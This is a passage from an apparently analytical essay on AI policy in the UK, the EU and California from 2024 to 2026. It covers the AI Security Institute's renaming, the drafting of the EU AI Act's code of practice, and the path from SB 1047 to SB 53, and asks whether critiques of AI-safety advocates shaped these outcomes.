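Stowell (2024) was not satisfied, noting that many of the commercial and research schemes Donelan cited also dated from before the shift towards safety. She contrasted about £400 million for the institute, and the prime minister's personal attention, with a failed series of roundtables on copyright. This comparison is the best evidence in the exchange that the focus on safety distracted the government from other issues. But the roundtables failed because AI companies and copyright holders could not agree, and a smaller safety budget would not have resolved their disagreement.

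Stowell also regretted that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against capture. In a second letter, Donelan (2024) replied that hiring technical experts had improved the government's understanding "without compromising our impartiality", and that the institute was not a regulator. She didn't offer to arrange the structured outside criticism of policy that the committee had proposed to counter groupthink.

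### Labour and the new name

Labour won the general election of July 2024. The *New Statesman* dates the new government's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting that November, when ministers were struggling with spending reviews and budget cuts. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on the existential threat from AI the year before, attended as a guest. In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presented AI as critical to growth. Shearer and Davies (2026) describe Labour's early language about AI as "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential".

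In February 2025 the summit was held in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit. US Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Three days after Vance spoke, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

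Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. He told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This claim is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak gave the institute, which included bias, or with Donelan's promise ten months earlier that it would examine harm to society.

Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Lords committee had put the challenge's funding at £400,000, about a thousandth of the institute's expected budget to the end of the decade. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His organisation studies AI's effects on society and had given evidence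 to the committee. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

The institute dropped the word "safety" but kept much of what the word had covered. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited an international report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's remit therefore still included loss of control, which critics had called speculative, but no longer included discrimination, which they had wanted at the centre.

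### Growth, Washington and the critics

No group of critics had asked for this combination. Scholars of present harms lost the part of the institute's remit they valued most. Investors who disliked talk of catastrophe could welcome the emphasis on growth, but the government kept testing models for catastrophic risks. On the day of the renaming, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the AI company whose EA ties had attracted the most criticism, which a minister acting on the origins critique would be unlikely to choose.

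A wish to please Washington is the better explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. British critics had complained that the institute might neglect bias, whereas American Republicans such as Ted Cruz accused AI safety bodies of censorship. Kyle answered the American complaint by ruling out work on both bias and freedom of speech. His statement to Parliament also praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. Vance's speech probably came too late to prompt the change, since a new team with the Home Office would have taken more than three days to arrange. But Donald Trump had been president since January, and his views on regulation were well known. Kyle did not copy the new name from Washington, which renamed its own institute later.

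Kyle gave other reasons, telling the Commons committee's chair that the new name matched public expectations and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. Both may be true, but neither required him to exclude bias from the institute's work. Most likely, a government short of money wanted growth and good relations with Washington, and security was the part of the institute's work it could most easily defend to both audiences.

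India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress. These themes were closer to the 2023 letter than Bletchley's had been. But India, as a large developing country, had its own reasons to care more about who benefits from AI than about frontier models, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the letter influenced the summit.

Events in Britain also bear on the distraction argument. When ministers stopped making warnings of catastrophe their main message, they turned to growth, and the institute dropped bias as a focus. If those warnings had been the main obstacle to action on discrimination, bias should have received more attention, not less. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* still holds, citing Clarke, that existential risk often overshadowed material harms in 2023. But it then describes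 a swift turn towards deregulation, in which even the superficial consensus on guardrails disappeared.

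## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union put its AI policy into binding law, and the successive drafts show how officials ranked the risks. One track of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and deals mainly with present harms. The other regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and many of the dangers it covers are ones that AI safety researchers worry about.

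### High-risk uses and systemic-risk models

On the first track, a company's duties depend on what its AI system is for. The Act bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on those it classes as high-risk and places few duties on most others. The high-risk uses fall into eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, migration and access to public services. AI that works as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, companies must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and a bank must assess how software could affect people's fundamental rights before using it to judge their creditworthiness.

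The second track covers general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, that carry "systemic risk". The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably damage health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

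Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act, gives examples of risks that would satisfy both research communities. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with making biological weapons, and models that copy themselves, as well as "harmful bias and discrimination", disinformation and loss of privacy.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to reach that total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its reach. Companies with such models must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks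 they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### How general-purpose models came in

The first track predates the 2023 quarrel over the open letters. In April 2021, Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton proposed a law that sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already asked the Commission's expert group to draw red lines around artificial general intelligence and AI that people can no longer control. The group did not take him seriously, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, has published several investigations of how the Act changed.

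Parliament was debating general-purpose systems by the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT's launch that November made the debate urgent. Soon afterwards the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to these systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, after heavy lobbying, Parliament had settled on separate and lighter duties for "foundation models". Their developers would have had to examine foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

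In October the negotiators were discussing an extra tier for "very capable foundation models" whose abilities people might not fully understand, possibly with regular checks by independent auditors. Within four months, the second track had shifted from harms that any large model might cause towards dangers specific to the most advanced ones. AI risk concern may have contributed, since this happened between the extinction statement and Britain's summit. But the new tier also suited Microsoft, which was asking governments to cover only the most capable models.

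### Who had access

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also lobbied on the Act. NEWS.am, summarising a *Politico* profile, reports that the institute influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft lost arguments to it. People in Brussels described its staff as pragmatic and technically competent.

The companies had far more access. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory described years of pressure from American technology firms, some of it through covert groups and experts they funded. It documented at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and business interests, as PYMNTS reported. For *Byte by byte*, the Observatory counted meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn:

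| Who held the meetings | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | 277 | 185 | About one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 |

MEPs registered 67 of their meetings in March, the month Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply, but later took this back. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material and objected to reporting on environmental impact. Critics of the pause letter had raised the use of copyrighted material and environmental impact as present harms.

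Meeting counts measure companies' access to officials but not their effect on the law. The companies also disagreed with each other, and Google asked the negotiators to reject a top tier that Microsoft could accept. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked firms about the Observatory's claims that they had lobbied to weaken human rights protections in EU law. Apple, TikTok and several trade associations rejected the claims, while Google and Meta did not reply.

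The most effective opposition in late 2023 came from Mistral AI, a French start-up. It was a few months old and had eighteen employees, but one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. He helped organise a letter from 150 European companies against the rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes a dinner at the Élysée Palace to which President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

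France, Germany and Italy then opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. On the day talks resumed in December, the Observatory published *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), which blamed the large American companies for the reversal. But its own evidence about Mistral suggests that French and German hopes for a national AI industry mattered at least as much.

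Spain, which was chairing the Council, led the governments that wanted to keep the rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about the abilities of language models, campaigned publicly during the dispute. The compromise kept binding duties for models with systemic risk and set lighter duties on documentation and copyright for most other models. A group that fears extinction and a group that distrusts large companies had both wanted stricter law on this question, and both got part of what they wanted.

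### The origins critique in Brussels

*Politico*'s profile of the Future of Life Institute is the clearest use of the origins critique during the negotiations. It described the institute as a Musk-backed lobby group with links to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires, and reported fears that the institute would draw attention away from more pressing issues. The negotiators still adopted rules for general-purpose models.

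Benifei made a version of the distraction argument himself. *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reported his answer to Altman's warnings of extinction. He accepted that such risks existed but did not want them "over-debated". "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios," he told Vanham and Gordon. He was defending a law that already concentrated on jobs, policing and the courts, and he did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

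The Observatory added in *Byte by byte* that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians. But the lobbying papers it published show companies attacking specific rules on transparency, copyright, energy and outside experts, rather than diverting attention to extinction.

In its September 2025 position paper *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch found both longtermism and effective altruism weak when applied to AI's social and political effects. It did not dismiss long-term risks, but objected to treating artificial general intelligence as the only thing that matters while existing models urgently need rules.

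The other text, Bertuzzi's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (2026), reported that many staff in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, have links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi argued that a focus on catastrophe was gaining influence there and might affect how the office regulates companies. His outlet, MLex, sells regulatory news to businesses and their advisers, so his most likely readers were those the office would regulate. Like the links reported from Washington and London in 2023, these do not show that any official has decided anything differently.

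### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Act leaves much of the detail about systemic risk to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show they are complying. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the four working groups. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

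DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six systemic risks from the first draft, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged two of them. Both drafts had discrimination on the main list, but the third draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, moved it off.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Place of discrimination |
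|---|---|---|
| First draft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft | The same, with automated AI research under loss of human oversight | Main list |
| Third draft | The same weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

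The final text is stricter about rights than the third draft but less strict than the first two. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page that reproduces the final text, every signatory must assess the four listed risks. Signatories must also search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and sexual images of children. They then decide which of these other risks are systemic.

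Suppose a company finds that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower. It must put discrimination on its initial list of risks, then ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older models show the same bias, the company can conclude that the risk is not systemic and end its assessment there. It cannot exclude the risk of biological weapons this way. For that risk, it must define measurable levels of danger, test the model against them and hold back its release if the risk is unacceptable.

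### The protest and the drafters' reasons

The people who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft of the code. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the final three-way deal between Parliament, Council and Commission. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models are covered with the list of risks those models pose. The eight signatories ranged from Greens to Christian Democrats and included Axel Voss, who had opposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

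Civil society groups protested too. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the draft had also made measures against child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the drafters for requiring a direct causal link between advanced capabilities and a risk. By contrast, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, complained that the draft defined risks outside any established scientific consensus.

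The drafters had published their criteria for selecting risks with the second draft. They looked for harm that could spread quickly, cause further harm or be irreversible, and for risks that international frameworks already recognised and a model's developer could assess. Several of these criteria favour catastrophes, but the drafters had still listed discrimination. In their July statement, the chairs emphasised the phrase "specific to" in the legal definition. They had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission to state that the chapter's duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of AI. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

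Both sides could cite the Act. Its definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities, and the drafters could reasonably argue that discrimination isn't one, since a weak old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. The negotiators left out that condition when they summarised the definition in their letter. But Recital 110 gives discrimination as an example of systemic risk. The definition also didn't change between the drafters putting discrimination on the compulsory list and taking it off, so the law alone can't explain why they changed their minds.

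Pressure from companies and from Washington may explain more. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports the investigators' finding that large technology firms had "structural advantages" from early in the process. Fortune (2025) reported lawmakers' fears that the Commission was weakening the code to appease President Trump. This evidence does not prove who persuaded the drafters. Companies also had reasons to dislike tests for loss of control, but the drafters kept them, perhaps because leading developers already ran similar tests and gave up little by promising to continue.

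The protest had some effect. Benifei said Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version, though he also thought the companies had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### The Digital Omnibus

The drafters' reading mattered more because the first track's duties for high-risk uses were not yet in effect. Those duties would cover a biased hiring tool even if the underlying model carried no systemic risk, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them, less than a month before most were due to apply.

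The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the date for uses such as hiring, policing and credit by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products got an extra year, to August 2028. According to the recitals, technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were appointed slowly, which together would have raised the cost of complying. There is some support for this explanation. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk to 19 May 2026, less than eleven weeks before the original deadline.

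The EU's willingness to wait had causes other than delays in paperwork. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already described a partial retreat from regulation, as European leaders worried about American and Chinese investment and a weakening alliance with Washington. Corporate Europe Observatory & LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) traced parts of the original proposals to industry demands and found that the Trump administration had helped. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that when talks broke down in the spring, the main dispute was over machinery and medical devices, so catastrophic risk was not what held up the deal.

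The Omnibus strengthened some protections against present harms. It banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. It also let more companies process sensitive personal data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Legislators were evidently still willing to act against a present harm when the abuse was obvious and few respectable businesses depended on it.

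### Which harms lost more

Protections against present harms weakened more, in both the code and the Act's timetable. Discrimination went from a risk that every signatory had to assess to one that a company may rule out, and the duties on discriminatory uses were delayed by sixteen months. Negotiators had already weakened these protections in 2023, when they agreed to let companies judge whether a system in a high-risk area posed a significant risk. Parliament's lawyers had warned that this left companies wide discretion.

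Lawmakers also weakened the rules on catastrophic risk. Independent audits were under discussion in October 2023, but the Act instead requires companies to evaluate their own models. The code adds access for outside evaluators. The duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them as it did the high-risk duties. The most likely reason for the difference is cost. The systemic-risk duties affect perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, whereas the high-risk duties affect employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state, and their governments can argue on their behalf.

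The code is the best European evidence for the distraction argument, because experts on catastrophic risk helped write a list of compulsory risks that kept loss of control and dropped discrimination. But the list had no fixed length, and the second draft had five compulsory risks, so there was room for both. Fear of catastrophe also did not delay the rules on hiring and policing.

The available evidence does not show that the origins critique influenced the Act. The closest evidence is Benifei's interview, in which he argues about priorities rather than about who holds them. His 2025 letter relies on the wording of the law, and the Omnibus recitals rely on standards and costs. The critique came too late to explain the first track, which dates from 2021, and both the code and the Omnibus were the opposite of what scholars of present harms wanted. ChatGPT, lobbying, French industrial policy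 and competition with the United States and China explain most of what happened.

Bertuzzi's March 2026 article, the most pointed use of the critique, appeared while legislators were still negotiating the Omnibus. They could have limited the AI Office's powers if the article had alarmed them, but they gave the office more AI systems to supervise and asked the Commission to provide it with enough money and permanent expert staff.

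## California: from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

The EU addressed discrimination and loss of control in the same law, but California handled them separately. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject. Opponents of SB 1047 had emphasized its sponsors' links to effective altruism. If the origins critique influenced policy anywhere, its influence should be visible here, because critics aimed it at a specific bill and the bill failed.

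### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, early the next year. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that was mainly worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power.

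The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No existing model came close to it in June 2024, according to an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

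- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from an AI system that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of similar severity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For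 a model just above the threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

### The case against the sponsors

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication about technology and politics, raised the possibility that one sponsor had a serious financial conflict. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety compliance tools and had launched that week. Developers who had to test and audit their models might become its customers. The article also said the center was closely associated with EA and had received around $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy.

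Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the fullest version of the argument in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which Pirate Wires published on 21 August, a week before the final votes. Ball wrote that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name", and that many effective altruists see openly available AI as a threat to all life and want a single laboratory or the government to control the technology. To explain why Wiener listened to them, Ball pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more homes, including $500,000 to one that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills.

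The housing grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy shared allies, but not that he took up AI as a favour. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post supporting the bill on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular among rationalists, gives a simpler explanation. It cites a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea at San Francisco "salons" where young researchers and activists discussed AI. The blogger adds that his ex-girlfriend once explained AI risk to the senator. Both sides therefore agree that Wiener got the idea from AI safety circles, but disagree about whether that discredits it.

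Ball's claim about the drafting fits the first version of the bill better than the last. In June, Assembly staff rewrote much of the bill, removing an exemption for models that developers judged safe and making outside audits compulsory. Wiener also rejected some requests from people worried about AI. At a hearing on 18 June, he said that he had refused to require licences, to make developers liable even when they had acted reasonably, or to let private citizens sue under the bill (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024).

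Ball was wrong that almost everyone outside EA opposed the bill. Its registered supporters included the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined them later. Ball later observed that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If so, they had reasons for supporting the bill that did not come from EA.

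The conflict-of-interest objection was stronger, because people who help write a rule should not profit from it. Hendrycks announced after the first article that he would give up his stake, and Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave away at about $20 million. The same standard applies to the bill's opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate openly shared AI. According to a report that Astral Codex Ten quotes, her article did not mention that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which led a public campaign against the bill.

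Investors and companies mostly argued about business. Ball says venture capitalists complained that the bill would hurt start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round to it after amendments. These positions make it hard to believe that the leading laboratories had commissioned the bill to keep out competitors. Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision, and that he was only asking companies to do the safety tests they had already promised. He told KQED, "It's not science fiction at all", and said that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons.

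The companies' opposition also led some on the left to support the bill. *Current Affairs*, which had published one of Émile Torres's first attacks on longtermism in 2021, ran an article supporting AI safety legislation. The magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, wrote that using AI had changed his mind about claims he once dismissed as hype.

### Liability and open-weight models

Many objections had nothing to do with who sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. A witness from a weather-forecasting company said that an arsonist could use the forecast he sold to farmers to find the driest day. He conceded that the bill would not cover his current model. Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, even over much smaller losses, and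 that his bill added only the attorney general as a possible plaintiff.

The problem was hardest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot cut off a user who misuses the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The June amendments dealt with part of this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

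Retraining was harder to deal with. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for altered copies of a model unless someone had retrained them with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of retraining. They noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The final text required only "reasonable care", but a cautious lawyer might still have advised a company against publishing its model's weights.

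Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to SB 1047's effect on open models, its "arbitrary thresholds" and the thin evidence behind it, and thought that the federal government should handle such risks. The blog From the New World quoted her and then offered to make explicit what it said she had only implied, that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its co-sponsor. Nothing in Lofgren's words suggests this, and her objections did not depend on who had written the bill.

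Some objections to SB 1047's content were also mistaken. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had wrongly described the bill's shutdown requirement, its penalties for perjury and which developers it covered.

### Sacramento's reasons

The origins critique is hard to find in what California's officials wrote and said. In April 2024 the staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quoted a complaint from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The staff replied by citing the extinction statement and endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That reply relied on the standing of the people who gave the warnings, which an origins critique is meant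 to undermine. But Chamber of Progress had attacked the warnings, not the movements behind them.

Nobody at the June hearing mentioned effective altruism or the sponsors' funding. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said no one had disputed the definition of critical harm with her. The committee approved the bill 8–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). But the hearing was a month before the first Pirate Wires article, so the silence shows only that the critique was not yet prominent. Legislators had more opportunity to use it in August, in floor debates and private meetings.

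Newsom had seen the whole campaign by the time he vetoed the bill, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention effective altruism or any of the sponsors, and it called the bill "well-intentioned". His main reason for the veto was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

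Newsom's reasoning partly resembles the distraction argument. He contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes, loss of privacy and disruption at work, and he wanted regulation to concentrate on how people use AI. But he did not claim that worry about catastrophe had crowded out other concerns. He wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His list of current risks omits discrimination, the harm that scholars such as Timnit Gebru most often raise.

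Newsom's reasoning is closer to the business lobby's. In June, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". In April, industry groups had asked legislators to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance, and Newsom cited the institute's work as a better model. He could have reached the same views independently, but business groups had put both points to the legislature before the first Pirate Wires article appeared.

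The Los Angeles Times mentioned the technology industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blog Astral Codex Ten goes further and suggests that Newsom was repaying donors. The investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog's account relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters and, like Ball's account of Wiener, explains a politician's decision by his associates. Lobbying is still a likelier cause of the veto than the origins critique, because the lobbyists' arguments, unlike the critique's, appear in the veto message.

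### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on rules for advanced AI. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li was one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, so the bill's supporters expected little from the group.

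The group's final report, in June 2025, nevertheless recommended much of what they had asked for. It favoured mandatory disclosure of how companies manage risk, whistleblower protections, incident reporting to the government and outside assessments of models. Wiener had begun the year with a narrow bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). He then used the report to expand it into a bill on frontier models. The Assembly changed the bill so much that the privacy committee had to hear it again on 11 September, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The bill passed within days.

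| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Risks covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting with little oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident involving weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or a model that evades control |
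| Duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework and reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with possible damages | No new duty of care; penalties for false statements, missing reports or breaking the company's own framework |
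| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |

Both bills also include whistleblower protections. The largest difference is that SB 1047 would have barred a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model from releasing it while the risk was unreasonable, whereas SB 53 requires the company to publish how it assesses and reduces such risks and to follow what it published. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have brought a $100 million penalty, which is 100 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

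### Lighter duties for the same risks

SB 53 still focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model evading human control, one of the dangers critics had most often called speculative. It does not cover biased hiring software or surveillance. It addresses nearly the same dangers as SB 1047, though the two bills differ in how much they require of companies. If the origins critique had persuaded Newsom that fears of these dangers were peculiar to one movement, he probably would not have signed a law about them.

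The four checks therefore give little evidence that the critique shaped the outcome. Neither the veto message nor the June hearing contains any trace of it. The veto came weeks after the Pirate Wires articles, so the timing fits, but the business objections fit equally well and began earlier. On direction, investors and companies got the lighter duties they wanted, while scholars of present harms got no change in priorities. The rival explanations are strong, since industry lobbying and the real difficulty over liability account for the provisions that were dropped. The critique's only documented effect was on Hendrycks's shares. It may also have made it easier for a Democratic governor to disappoint the bill's supporters, though nothing he wrote suggests it.

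After the veto, even Ball called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, and he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules, whistleblower protections or audits. SB 53 contains the first two. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws, while the White House attacked state regulation of AI in general.

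## The fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

President Trump's administration was seeking preemption, a federal rule that would override or block state AI laws, in the summer of 2025, before California passed SB 53. That autumn two of the president's AI advisers began attacking the people behind such state laws. The origins critique, which Ted Cruz had taken from newspapers in 2024 and used to question other people's staff, was now coming from officials who wrote federal AI policy.

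### Washington changes course

After Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" as the UK government also did. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists the plan among the steps that preceded Trump's order against state AI laws.

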